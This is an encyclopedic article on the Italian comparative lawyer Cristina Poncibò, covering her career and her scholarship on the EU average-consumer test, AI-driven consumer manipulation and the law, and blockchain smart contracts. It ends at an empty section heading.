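# Cristina Poncibò: career and work in comparative private law

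## Education and academic career

Cristina Poncibò is an Italian legal scholar and Full Professor of Comparative Private Law at the University of Turin. She writes on consumer law, contract law and the law of new technologies, and has edited several international volumes on artificial intelligence and on smart contracts, which are computer programs that carry out agreed steps automatically.

Comparative private law is the study of how different legal systems regulate relations between private parties, in areas such as contracts, property and liability. Much of it concerns the two main Western legal families, civil law and common law. Civil law countries, such as Italy, France and Germany, base their private law on codes, while common law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, base it on court precedent.

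A manufacturer offers a machine at a fixed price and promises to keep the offer open for thirty days. On the tenth day, the price of steel jumps and the manufacturer withdraws the offer before the buyer has answered. Under the Italian Civil Code, the buyer can still accept within the thirty days and hold the manufacturer to the price. In England, the manufacturer may withdraw, because courts generally do not enforce a promise if nothing was given in return. A buyer there who wants certainty can pay a token sum for the promise. Nearly every American state has moved away from the English rule for merchants who make such a promise in a signed document, so the difference is not simply one between civil-law and common-law systems. A comparative lawyer wants to know why the rules differ and which of them suits a sale between a seller in Turin and a buyer in London.

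Poncibò describes her own interest similarly, but with more emphasis on regulation than sales. On her University of Turin staff page, *Cristina Poncibò*, she places her research at the intersection of law, science and technology. She explains that her background in comparative law draws her to how different jurisdictions handle similar regulatory problems and what they can learn from one another.

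### Degrees and first jobs

Poncibò's public profiles date from different years and do not always agree. The fullest recent one, *Cristina Poncibò*, is on the website of ITC-ILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre in Turin, and dates from 2024 at the earliest. It lists a bachelor's degree and a master's in EU private law from Turin, a doctorate in comparative law from Florence, and a Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society from Cambridge.

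Poncibò graduated summa cum laude from Turin and received her PhD from Florence in 2005, according to the European University Institute's *Annual Report Academic Year 2006-2007*. The doctorate is her only degree with a firm date. For her master's-level qualification from Turin, Georgetown Law lists an LLM and the European Law Institute's *Cristina Poncibó* lists an MA. These are probably different English names for the same qualification.

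Poncibò seems to have taken her Cambridge degree in the ethics of AI well into her academic career, after she had begun to publish on AI law. No public profile gives the year, but her Georgetown Law and European Law Institute profiles do not mention the degree. Both date from about 2021, since they list a book of that year as forthcoming.

Outside the university, she was an associate at a UK law firm, according to ITC-ILO. The European Law Institute describes it as a "magic circle" firm in London, meaning one of a handful of the city's leading commercial practices. Neither source names the firm. She was also an intern at the Italian Competition Authority, which polices cartels and unfair commercial practices towards consumers, two subjects that recur in her teaching and writing. No public dates are available for either job.

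### Fellowships and posts

After her doctorate, she held a postdoctoral fellowship in the Lagrange Project, with support from the CRT Foundation, a Turin grant-making body, and McGill University in Montreal. The project began in 2003 and has funded more than 800 young researchers in data science and complex systems, according to the ISI Foundation's *The Lagrange Project*. An older version of ITC-ILO's *Cristina Poncibò* gives her subject as comparative law and the challenge of complex systems. No source gives the fellowship's exact dates, but it must fall between her doctorate in 2005 and her move to Florence in autumn 2006.

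Poncibò moved to the European University Institute, a postgraduate institution in the hills above Florence, where she was a Max Weber Fellow in 2006–07. The institute's *Max Weber Alumni Bio* confirms the year. The European Commission funded the fellowship programme, which opened in September 2006 with forty fellows from law, economics, history and political science. It combined research time with training in academic writing, presenting and teaching. Her mentor was Christian Joerges, a German scholar of European private and economic law.

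Nearly all the work that the European University Institute lists under her name for that year concerns consumers. She was preparing a book on models for protecting consumers' collective interests, and published an article with Rossella Incardona on the "average consumer" in EU law. She and four colleagues also responded to a European Commission consultation on revising EU consumer law. Afterwards she returned to Turin as a researcher in comparative law, a rank below associate professor in the Italian system.

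Her Marie Curie fellowship came three years after her Max Weber fellowship, although some profiles list it first. She held this EU research grant at the Université Panthéon-Assas (Paris II), for a project with the short title "EU Networks". Up2Europe's *Networks in European Law*, a copy of the official project record, dates the work from 1 September 2010 to 31 August 2012. The official record in CORDIS, the EU's research database, does not name the fellow, but the title, grant scheme and Paris host match her profile.

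The project started from a practical difficulty in enforcing EU consumer and competition law. The EU makes these rules for the whole Union, but national authorities and courts do most of the enforcing, and their powers largely stop at their national borders. The Consumer Protection Cooperation network and the European Competition Network help by allowing national authorities to share information and coordinate their cases. The two networks formed one of the project's case studies.

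The other case study covered the European standardisation organisations, private bodies that write technical standards for product safety. A manufacturer who follows the relevant standard can generally presume that its product meets the EU's legal requirements, so a text written by private experts has nearly the force of law. According to the CORDIS record, which describes the aims of the research but not its results, Poncibò planned to study both kinds of network across the usual boundary between public and private law, using interviews and theory borrowed from sociology and political science, and to examine the networks' international role.

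No public profile dates her promotions at Turin. She was a researcher in 2007. The University of Turin's *L'Università degli Studi di Torino in Provincia Granda*, a history of the university's branch in the province of Cuneo from 2001 to 2015, names her, without a rank, among the law teachers reporting on the degree in Italian and European law there. The older ITC-ILO profile, which already lists a book from 2019, gives her rank as associate professor. By about 2021, Georgetown Law and the European Law Institute were calling her "Professor", and ITC-ILO's recent profile lists her as "Full Professor".

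Poncibò most likely became a full professor between 2019 and 2021. It may have been later, because English-language pages sometimes use "professor" for associate professors too. She became an associate professor sometime between 2007 and about 2019.

### Visiting posts and memberships

In the 2021–22 academic year, Poncibò was a faculty member at Georgetown's Center for Transnational Legal Studies in London. According to Georgetown Law, she taught a course there on the law and policy of technological innovation in autumn 2021. In 2022–23 she was a visiting scholar at Oxford's Institute of European and Comparative Law.

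ITC-ILO lists 2023–24 and 2024–25 for her fellowship at the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum (TTLF), which Stanford Law School runs with the University of Vienna's law school. Both profiles from about 2021 already call her a fellow of the forum, so either she held the fellowship more than once or ITC-ILO lists only its latest years. Her work with the forum includes a paper with Umberto Nizza in the University of Vienna's *TTLF Working Paper Series* on very large antitrust fines in digital markets. It compares EU and US approaches and considers how such fines affect compliance.

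ITC-ILO recently listed Poncibò as a member of the Italian Association of Comparative Law, the Academic Society for Competition Law, the Society for European Contract Law and the European Law Institute's special interest group on digital law. Her own page also lists the Italian Society for Science and Technology Studies. She represents Turin's law department in the American comparative law association and is an affiliate of the Collegio Carlo Alberto, a research institute in Turin.

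The profiles from about 2021 also list affiliations with Juris Diversitas, the Law and Society Association, and the International Association of Comparative Law, for which Georgetown Law names her a national rapporteur. ITC-ILO's newer list omits these affiliations, so they may have lapsed. Competition Policy International's undated profile, *Cristina Poncibò*, adds a faculty role in the Law School Global League. Several profiles also mention regular work as a legal expert for European institutions and international organisations, without naming them or the subjects of the work.

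### Teaching and funded projects

Poncibò's longest-running responsibility outside the ordinary law degree is Turin's Master in International Trade Law. The university runs it with ITC-ILO and two bodies that work to bring national laws closer together: UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, and UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome for the unification of private law. For example, UNCITRAL prepared the 1980 UN convention on international sales of goods, under which a seller who makes clear that an offer is irrevocable cannot withdraw it. Italian law has a similar rule. The convention applies to most sales between companies in countries that have joined it, which include Italy but not the United Kingdom.

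According to ITC-ILO, Poncibò was the programme's scientific director from 2015–16 to 2017–18 and in 2022–23, and has held the post again since 2024–25. In about 2021, the European Law Institute described her as one of the programme's coordinators.

The University of Turin lists her law department courses as including international contracts, the international sale of goods, and comparative legal systems (taught in Cuneo). She also teaches a distance course on comparative law and the cultures of food. Around 2021, Georgetown Law also listed EU competition law and a course on blockchain and the law among her subjects. She has served on the scientific committee of Turin's doctoral programme in Law, the Individual and the Market, and she invites dissertations on platform regulation, digital competition, AI governance, and digital enforcement.

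Poncibò was still teaching at the University of Turin in 2026. The law school's noticeboard, *Avvisi ed eventi*, carries her notice of 18 February about a course due to start on the 26th, and there is no sign of a change of post that year. In November 2025 she and Piotr Tereszkiewicz gave an online book talk on European insurance law in the digital age, which IUSE, a Turin institute for European studies, lists among its events.

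Some of her teaching is also funded project work. Platformlaw, which covers the EU's rules for online platforms and the data economy, is a Jean Monnet module, a university course on European integration that the EU helps to pay for. Poncibò was one of a team of five. According to Silvia Martinelli's *Curriculum Vitae*, Martinelli, then a postdoctoral fellow working with Poncibò, coordinated the 36-month project, which had a budget of 30,000 euros.

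The course began in spring 2022 as three twenty-hour seminars. PLATFORMLAW's *Previous editions* lists their subjects as contract automation in the EU's digital single market, then platforms and AI, then the data economy and AI. The plan was to merge them into a single course for the following two years. The funding period should therefore be over, although Poncibò's page still lists Platformlaw among her courses and her active projects.

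Retel is also a Jean Monnet module, on reshaping legal education for future lawyers. Its September 2022 seminars opened with the closing event of the Entrepreneurship and Innovation Law Lab, a Turin course that Poncibò directs with her colleague Riccardo de Caria. At the event, students handed in their final papers and the organisers presented the results of the lab's second year, according to IUSE.

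The other projects on her University of Turin page are closer to research. Parasol deals with the responsibility and accountability of online platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on the duties of online intermediaries. Detokode is about tokenisation, the practice of representing an asset or a right as a transferable digital unit, usually on a blockchain. Tutela, short for "Turin Tech Law", concerns the social uses of law and technology.

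R2CA ("the right to clean air"), a project on public participation and conflict over air quality in Italian and other EU cities, is further from private law. The page also lists projects on the EU's eastern neighbours, on relations between Europe and Russia, including sanctions, and on European integration in the southern Balkans. She gives neither dates nor her own role for any of these projects, and her role probably varies considerably given the range of subjects.

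## Her work on consumer law

Poncibò's early work on consumer law centres on the "average consumer", the imaginary shopper whom EU courts use to decide whether an advertisement or sales method is unfair. She and Rossella Incardona, then a lawyer at Freshfields in Rome, argued in *The average consumer, the unfair commercial practices directive, and the cognitive revolution* (2007) that the test demands more knowledge and better reasoning than real shoppers have. More recently, Poncibò has written about online platforms that use AI to influence what people buy.

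### Where the test came from

The legal concept of the average consumer began as a way to settle trade disputes. An EU country may restrict imports to protect its consumers, but how much protection they need depends on how careful they are. In the Cassis de Dijon case of 1979, Germany had barred a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a label stating the alcohol content would protect buyers well enough.

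The Court applied similar reasoning to advertising. In 1995 it considered a Mars ice cream bar wrapper that promised 10% extra on a coloured band covering much more than a tenth of the wrapper. It held that a reasonably careful shopper would not take the size of the band as a measure of the extra ice cream.

Incardona and Poncibò trace the usual wording of the test to the Gut Springenheide case of 1998. A German company sold "six-grain" eggs, although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The Court told the German judges to consider what an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" would expect from the description. Judges who found this difficult were allowed but not required to order a survey or an expert report.

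In some later cases, the Court expected shoppers to be quite diligent. It held in 2000 that the jam maker Darbo could call its product "naturally pure" even though it contained a gelling agent, because the agent was on the ingredients list. Yet in trademark cases, EU judges assumed that the average consumer pays little attention to the shape and colour of dishwasher tablets and remembers brands imperfectly. Incardona and Poncibò doubted that anyone could predict how attentive a court would expect the average consumer to be.

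The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the 2005 EU law against misleading and aggressive sales practices, firmly established the test in legislation. A court applying the directive first checks a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. If the practice is not on the list, the court identifies the consumers the practice reaches or targets. For an ordinary food product, this group is the general public, but for a toy advertisement it may be children.

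The court then decides whether the practice would mislead or pressure an average member of that group, and would probably lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A general clause covers other practices that fall short of professional standards and seriously distort consumers' behaviour. Judges can rely on their own view of how a typical consumer would react, because the test is not statistical.

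### The objection from psychology

Incardona and Poncibò thought the test assumed an economist's ideal shopper, who gathers information, compares the options and picks the best one. If people shopped like that, the law could protect them mainly by making sure they received accurate information. Incardona and Poncibò drew on cognitive psychology and behavioural economics to argue that people do not shop this way.

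They began with information, arguing that a warning is useless if nobody notices it and that a long list of warnings can hide the one that matters. People also tend to see what they expect and to rely on memory and simple rules, such as buying whatever was good enough last time, even when they know something better may be available. The same person may study a washing machine's specifications but buy a carton of milk without reading anything.

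Incardona and Poncibò also questioned the assumption that consumers are rational. Shoppers in a good mood decide faster and are easier to persuade, and some people buy a car partly for status. Patients often follow their doctor's advice instead of the leaflet in the box, and customers trust salespeople similarly. The paper also cited the American legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued that manufacturers can exploit such habits through advertising and pricing. If so, sellers partly cause buyers' mistakes, and it makes less sense to hold buyers responsible for them.

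They also argued that it is odd for EU law to assume in one place that people read the label and think it over, when other EU rules already allow for impulsive decisions made under pressure. For example, buyers have a cooling-off period in which they can cancel certain contracts.

The directive has a separate rule for groups that are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Incardona and Poncibò thought this rule unnecessary and paternalistic. They argued that if a company aims a product at elderly people, a court can simply use the average elderly person as its standard. They also saw no clear way to identify a "credulous" group, and doubted that many older people would accept that their judgment was impaired.

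They concluded that courts should interpret the average consumer test more flexibly or even abandon it. They proposed replacing the average consumer with simply "the consumer", who reflects social, psychological and cultural factors, may be naturally vulnerable, and is not assigned an artificial level of attention. For labelling, they recommended printing a small amount of essential information on the product and providing the rest in the shop or online.

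Incardona and Poncibò's criticism of the average consumer test is stronger than their proposed replacement. A judge told to picture "the consumer" would still have to decide how carefully that person reads a contract. They did not run their own experiments or estimate how often the test leads courts to the wrong result. They showed that the average consumer in the case law is unrealistic, but this does not settle how much carelessness the law should protect.

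### A loan and an insurance policy

Seventeen years later, much the same criticism reached the Court of Justice in an Italian case. Compass Banca, a consumer lender, offered its borrowers insurance when they signed for a loan. The insurance was optional and covered some risks unrelated to the loan.

The Italian Competition Authority, where Poncibò was once an intern, argued that many borrowers took the two contracts for a single package because of the way the bank presented them. This is a framing effect, in which people react differently to the same choice depending on how it is presented. The authority also pointed out that loan applicants often need money quickly. On the traditional view, a borrower who has clear documents can see that there are two contracts and that the second is optional.

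The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. Compass Banca thought this disproportionate and offered other changes, which the authority considered inadequate. In November 2019 the authority found that the bank had used an aggressive commercial practice and fined it 4.7 million euros. The bank lost its first court challenge and appealed to Italy's Council of State, which asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether the average consumer should still be understood as the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

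The Court replied in November 2024, in case C-646/22. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the Court kept the definition but said the average consumer had never been perfectly rational. A person who is only "reasonably" observant can make mistakes, so national courts may take cognitive biases into account. Earlier judgments had allowed for inattention in particular areas, such as trademarks and food labels, but here the Court recognised bias in general terms.

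The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a risk of bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. An authority must show that, in the specific circumstances, the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, the Court also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always unfair, even if there is no cooling-off period and the offer is likely to create a framing bias.

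An authority can still require a cooling-off period once it has established that a particular trader's practice is unfair, but it must first consider whether another measure would work equally well and interfere less with the trader's business. The Court left it to the Italian judges to apply these rules to Compass Banca. It would help them to know, for example, how many borrowers buy the insurance on the day of the loan and how many still want it a week later.

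### How far the law has met the criticism

The judgment meets part of the criticism in the 2007 article. Lawyers can now cite the Court of Justice when they argue that ordinary, reasonably careful people make predictable mistakes. But Incardona and Poncibò wanted a test that starts from how people behave, and the Court has left it to whoever challenges a practice to prove the effect of a bias in each case. Hinrichs and De Hert, who cite the article among the earlier criticisms, call the change very cautious and the threshold for proof rather high.

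There is also some experimental evidence on whether the Court's assumptions are realistic. For *Towards the “real” consumer*, Davola (2025) recruited 250 people in Europe through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They answered questions about product labels in eight scenarios, seven based on Court of Justice cases and one on an EU position about labels of origin. Davola split them into two groups, which in most scenarios saw different labels or answered different questions.

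About 75% of the participants said that they always or often read labels, but their other answers suggested otherwise. One group saw a béarnaise sauce with no eggs in its ingredients list. On average, they rated the likelihood that it contained eggs at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the original case, the Court had assumed that buyers would check the list.

Other results were closer to the Court's more recent decisions. In Teekanne (2015), the Court held that an accurate ingredients list may not be enough to correct a misleading picture on the front of a box of tea. In one of Davola's groups, 27% gave the highest rating to the likelihood that a tea with fruit on the box contained fruit, compared with 9% for a tea with plainer packaging.

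Davola concludes that the Court's decisions mostly match how people behave, but that its reasons often do not. The Clinique scenario is an exception. The Court held in 1994 that this brand name would not make shoppers think a cosmetic had medical effects, but 56% of participants leaned towards thinking it did.

The sample is small and unrepresentative, with 79% men and an average age of 28. The questionnaire asked about household income in 2017, so the data are probably from around 2018. People may also read a label on a screen differently from one in a shop. Still, the results support the 2007 claim that shoppers often ignore information on labels. They give less support to the idea that the average consumer test regularly produces wrong decisions.

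National courts matter at least as much, because they decide most individual cases. *The National Lives of EU Consumer Standards* (December 2025), by Esposito, Grochowski and colleagues, summarises reviews of case law from 19 jurisdictions, including EU countries, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It finds that national courts broadly follow the Court of Justice, with two notable exceptions. They often expect less effort from people reading small print, which is the direction Incardona and Poncibò wanted. But some courts reduce protection for buyers of luxury goods or sophisticated financial products, treating these buyers as above-average consumers.

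The same study supports what Incardona and Poncibò wrote about vulnerability. National courts rarely use the special rule for vulnerable consumers. They tend instead to ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, which is almost exactly what the 2007 article had recommended.

### The case for keeping the test

A company that sells the same product across the EU needs to know in advance what it may print on the packet. A common standard helps, even if no consumer matches it exactly. Incardona and Poncibò partly accept this. They call the test useful and anti-paternalistic, and they want sellers to know the legal threshold before they enter a market. This is hard to reconcile with their own proposal, which would make much more depend on the facts of each case.

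The other main argument is proportionality. Almost any advertisement will confuse someone, and banning everything that misleads the most trusting shopper would deprive everyone else of truthful information. In *European “consumer” notion*, a comment on the year's cases, Luzak (2025) found it reassuring that the Court had repeated in Compass Banca that a practice is not banned if it would mislead only a very credulous or naive person. Biases also vary from person to person, so some scholars, Davola reports, think a new benchmark based on psychology would work no better than the present one.

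The certainty argument also has weaknesses. Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to disagree about when someone has proved the effect of a bias, because the Court gave them little guidance. The 19-jurisdiction study found broad agreement on the test itself, but hardly any of that case law can reflect the new ruling yet. It is probably best to keep the average consumer as a common starting point and use surveys and experiments more often to find out how people actually respond. This would address much of the 2007 criticism.

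### AI platforms and the planned Digital Fairness Act

In *AI Platforms*, Poncibò (2024) accepts that AI benefits online shopping but argues that it seriously threatens consumers' autonomy, their ability to make their own choices. She examines three sets of EU rules: the proposal for the AI Act (which became the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), the Digital Services Act, and consumer law. She focuses on two areas where these rules overlap, duties to disclose information and recommender systems, which can show each shopper something different. The chapter appeared in DiMatteo, Poncibò and Howells's *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law*.

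Suppose a shopping app detects that a user buys impulsively late at night and starts recommending expensive items to her at midnight. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations. If it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, it must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling. The act also bans manipulative interfaces, except where the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers the practice, so a sales tactic like this one would usually fall under the directive. A court would again have to apply the average-consumer standard and decide which group's average to use, even though the app picked the offer for one person.

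The original AI Act proposal of 2021 would have done little to protect a consumer manipulated into spending too much money. It banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

Poncibò finds gaps and inconsistencies between the three regimes and concludes that the laws need new articles on problems specific to AI. For example, several rules apply to the app, but the midnight shopper may still have to prove that it would have distorted an average person's decision, while the company holds most of the evidence. But new articles could add to the overlap Poncibò describes unless they also make clear which law takes priority.

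The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, closes part of the gap. Its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. Financial harm can now count, but it must be significant, so a few unwanted purchases would probably still fall outside the ban. The technique must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have taken, wording that closely follows the 2005 directive.

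The European Commission plans to deal with manipulative design more directly in a Digital Fairness Act. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen first put forward the idea in 2024, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank EPC. Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already covers the harms in question. The *DFA Background Paper* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that current consumer law lacks the tools to deal with systematic manipulation. Poncibò's call for new articles puts her closer to EDRi on this point.

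Compass Banca strengthens the case for new rules. It is hard to prove that a practice distorts behaviour "in the particular circumstances" even when every borrower receives the same two contracts, and harder when an algorithm changes the offer from user to user. Authorities would have much less to prove under a rule about the design itself, such as a ban on making a subscription harder to cancel than to start.

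*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, recommends something similar. It proposes that companies design their interfaces so that people can easily use their rights, and that courts take "fairness by design" into account when interpreting a trader's professional duties. It also recommends that the act target specific problems, so that businesses that do not cause them avoid extra burdens.

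In February 2026, CERRE expected the Commission to publish its proposal in the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

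## Her work on blockchain and smart contracts

Poncibò's main work on technology is *Il Diritto Comparato e la Blockchain* ("Comparative Law and Blockchain", 2020), an open-access book in Italian. She argues that computer networks can make rules for their own users but still need state law for those rules to have effect outside the network. She prefers a few international principles to a rush of national statutes.

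### An insurance policy that pays by itself

A blockchain is a digital record that many computers keep copies of. New entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, the block's fingerprint changes, the later blocks no longer match, and the other computers reject the altered copy. On Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, computers compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of electricity, and the winner earns new bitcoins. A cheat would have to redo this work faster than everyone else, so users generally treat a payment as final after about six more blocks.

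Smart contracts are self-executing programs, most of which run on a blockchain. According to Poncibò, AXA was the first insurer to use them for flight-delay insurance. In an example with invented figures, a passenger pays 10 euros to insure a flight from Turin to London, and the insurer places digital currency worth 200 euros under the program's control. If the plane lands more than two hours late, the program sends the money to the passenger, who does not have to file a claim. Once the program is on the blockchain, neither side can change it.

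The program has no access to airport data, so it needs an oracle, a source that supplies facts from the outside world. An oracle can be a person, a sensor, or software that reads a website. The program treats every report as true. If the plane lands 20 minutes late but the oracle reports 150, the program pays out 200 euros. If the plane is 150 minutes late but the oracle reports 20, the passenger gets nothing. A bank could correct such a mistake in its own records, but on a blockchain nobody can reverse the payment unless the programmers planned for it.

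Poncibò discusses this as the "paradox of oracles". A blockchain spreads its record over many computers so that no single failure can corrupt it, but a contract that depends on one oracle has a single point of failure again. She concludes that users probably have to trust the oracle more than they would a bank, because its mistakes are hard to undo. Reputation scores do not solve the problem, in her view, because even the most trusted source can cheat once. She has more confidence in oracles that combine several independent sources. Combining sources should work well for landing times, which are easy to check, but less well for something like the severity of an injury, which a doctor has to judge.

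### What happens to contract remedies

Much of contract law deals with people who fail to do what they promised. A smart contract largely removes that problem, but it also removes some of the ways people protect themselves. Poncibò points out that a buyer can no longer withhold payment when the seller has not delivered. The two sides also cannot simply agree to cancel the deal, as Italian law would allow. A program cannot apply an open standard such as good faith or adjust the terms after an unforeseen event.

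Her most extreme example is a program that pays for a murder, which would make the payment as reliably as it would an insurance payout. A judge could not stop the payment with an injunction, because no one has the power to interfere on an open blockchain. National law still determines the transaction's legal effects. In the flight example, the insurer could sue the passenger to recover the 200 euros, and a passenger who wrongly received nothing could sue the insurer. To sue, each side must know who the other is, but many blockchain users appear only under a pseudonym.

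Poncibò had worked on this problem earlier with Larry DiMatteo, an American contract lawyer. In *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies* (2018), they conclude that courts and arbitrators will still hear disputes about smart contracts, for example over whether a term is legal or contrary to public policy. To keep such disputes rare, they recommend building remedies into the program, some "proactive" and some "reactive". They also stress that some rules of contract law are as immutable as a blockchain, so technology cannot make them obsolete. They returned to the subject in a chapter of their 2019 Cambridge handbook, *Smart Contracts*.

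For the flight policy, a proactive measure might require matching reports from two oracles before any payment, and a reactive one might hold the money for 48 hours so that either side can object. These precautions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with Poncibò's warning in the 2020 book that adding clauses for unforeseen events would undermine the automation and immutability that make smart contracts attractive. She seems to overstate the conflict, at least for simple contracts. A passenger who waits two days for an automatic payment is still better off than one who has to fill in forms.

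Some rules are harder to automate. EU law entitles air passengers to compensation for certain cancellations and long delays, and German scholars have considered whether a smart contract could pay it. Poncibò draws on their work to explain the difficulty, which is that an airline owes no compensation for a cancellation caused by extraordinary circumstances it could not have avoided. A program can calculate the length of a delay, but someone has to decide whether the airline could have avoided the problem. At least one scholar thinks a suitable oracle could identify the cause, although that would largely leave the legal decision to the oracle.

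### Networks with their own rules

The book opens with the "plantoid", a metal flower at a 2015 blockchain workshop in Sydney that danced when visitors sent it bitcoins. Once it had collected enough money, its program would commission an artist to build another one. According to Poncibò, nobody owns the plantoid. She uses it to introduce what she calls the *sopramondo*, or "overworld", of networks that exist everywhere but have no particular location, and whose participants trade across borders under rules written in code.

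Comparative lawyers have traditionally studied the law of particular places. Poncibò wants them to study blockchain networks too, but she doubts the claim that these networks are beyond state control. She traces this claim to the internet enthusiasts of the 1990s, who expected cyberspace to govern itself. One group set up a data haven on Sealand, a wartime sea fort off the English coast whose occupants had declared it independent. Governments regulated the internet anyway, mostly through the companies that provide access to it.

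Poncibò describes what governs a blockchain using an idea from the Italian comparative lawyer Rodolfo Sacco. Sacco used the term "legal formants" for the different elements, such as statutes, judgments and scholarship, that together make up the law of a place. Her four formants for blockchains are the technical design, social norms, the market and state law. The first two come from inside the network and the other two from outside.

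The code limits what users can do in advance, without the threat of a penalty. The market affects which networks attract users and what they trade. Social norms are harder to see, but one became visible in 2016 after an attack on The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. An attacker used a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some 60 million dollars. Ethereum's community responded with a "fork", a new version of the chain that undid the theft. Poncibò treats this as the start of a social norm for extreme cases. A blockchain is therefore immutable only as long as the people who run it want it to be, though they would be unlikely to split the chain over a 200-euro insurance payment.

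Her list owes more to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig than to Sacco. Lessig had already named the same four forces as regulators of behaviour online, and summed up the role of technical design in the phrase "code is law". Sacco's formants are different versions of the law that lawyers can find side by side in one country, whereas the market is a pressure on behaviour. Still, the broader list helps to explain a case like The DAO, where a lawyer who looked only at statutes and judgments would have missed the decisive event.

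### A machine-made law merchant

Medieval merchants developed their own trading rules because local law did not suit long-distance commerce. Lawyers call these rules *lex mercatoria*, the law merchant, and use the same term for the rules that international businesses now make through standard contracts. Poncibò adds a third version, *lex mercatoria ex machina*, in which people who may be strangers trade digital currencies and tokens (the subject of her later Detokode project) under rules that the software applies to everyone, wherever they live. The contract both carries out the exchange and helps to govern the network.

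She accepts that technology can regulate trade in this way, but not that it can replace the law. Private programmers may write code without the public debate that legislators hold over statutes. Contract law protects people who were under pressure or lacked legal capacity, and a program does not guarantee those protections. Interpreting a rule also takes human judgment. She therefore calls the networks semi-autonomous.

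Blockchains and smart contracts also depend on the state for practical reasons. Poncibò argues that a token representing a flat is of little use if its buyer cannot claim the flat. A state court may have to enforce an arbitrator's decision in a blockchain dispute, and anyone who exchanges digital currency for euros has to follow the rules on money.

The state can also act against the people involved. In 2018 the American communications regulator traced a Bitcoin mining device in Brooklyn that was interfering with a telecoms network, and ordered its operator to stop using it. Similarly, American courts could act against the music service Napster in 2001 because, although its users swapped files directly with one another, the company ran the index they used to find files.

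### Five countries, one program

Whether a smart contract is legally a contract depends partly on the jurisdiction. Poncibò finds that American lawyers are the most willing to treat it as one. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most state sales law, lets people form a contract in almost any manner that shows agreement. Other American laws already recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Arizona went further and provided that a contract does not lose its legal effect just because it contains a smart contract term. Several states copied or adapted this provision.

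She is less comfortable with how American courts have come to treat a procedure, such as a click on a website, as consent. If running a program is enough to show consent, very little may remain of the idea that a contract requires two people to agree. This concern connects with her work on consumers, since people who do not read food labels are unlikely to read computer code.

The United Kingdom chose to clarify its existing law. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, suspended its project while a government-backed taskforce took up the question. The taskforce distinguished a smart contract, which may be only code, from a "smart legal contract", which is or forms part of a binding agreement. In a statement of November 2019, it concluded that ordinary English contract principles could apply, and the Law Commission reached much the same view two years later.

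French scholars mostly see a smart contract as a way to carry out a contract already made. SACEM, the French society that collects music royalties, has considered using the technology to divide concert revenue among everyone entitled to a share. German scholars are similarly cautious, though they accept that a program can serve as an offer to the public. One of their examples is a refrigerator that orders more food when supplies run low. Poncibò thinks the contracting party is probably the owner, who consented by switching the function on.

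Some Italian scholars think people can express their agreement directly in code, while others see a smart contract only as a tool, such as a device that stops a car from starting when the buyer misses several instalments. Poncibò takes a middle position. In her view, a smart contract is not a new type of contract, but the parties can use one to make an agreement if the usual legal requirements are met.

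Poncibò finds both views in both common law and civil law, so the contrast between the two traditions is weaker than it first appears. In the flight example, the classification would hardly matter. The passenger and the insurer have an ordinary policy in ordinary language, so lawyers in all five countries could agree that there is a contract and that the program only pays the money. The classification becomes important when the code is the only text, or when it differs from what the parties agreed in words. In 2020 she knew of no judgments on the second situation.

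### Her case for international principles

The book's last chapter compares five ways in which states can respond to blockchain. They can:

- wait and monitor the technology
- apply the law they already have
- issue soft law, meaning guidance and principles without binding force
- set up "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision
- pass binding rules

Poncibò criticises the "regulatory anxiety" of national legislatures, which she thinks too often rush through poor laws to attract technology companies. She also thinks a national law cannot fully govern a worldwide network. She instead proposes international principles of self-regulation, which the industry would develop under the guidance of states and international organisations. If states do regulate, she prefers a minimum of general principles to detailed rules.

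The trade in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else such as an interest rate, offers a working model. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) publishes a standard agreement that banks around the world use for these deals. In *The Digitalization of Contracts in International Trade and Finance*, Poncibò (2021) describes industry self-regulation as central to smart derivative contracts and to smart versions of Incoterms, the standard terms that settle who pays for transport and who bears the risk when goods cross borders.

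Poncibò's own warning about programmers is a serious difficulty for this proposal, because self-regulation could easily give them more authority. In the second chapter of the book, she observes that a blockchain's main developers both write its rules and, in effect, apply them, and that nothing guarantees they will respect fundamental rights. She fears a "technocracy" that serves private economic interests.

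ISDA does not remove the worry, because banks that trade derivatives have lawyers on both sides and can refuse a bad standard term, while an airline passenger has no part in the negotiation. Poncibò answers that state law should require openness about how developers design a network, and that states might even take part in networks as promoters and coordinators. That is reasonable, but much of the protection would then come from the state. Her proposal is most convincing for trade between professionals and needs binding consumer law alongside it.

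### The Italian statute

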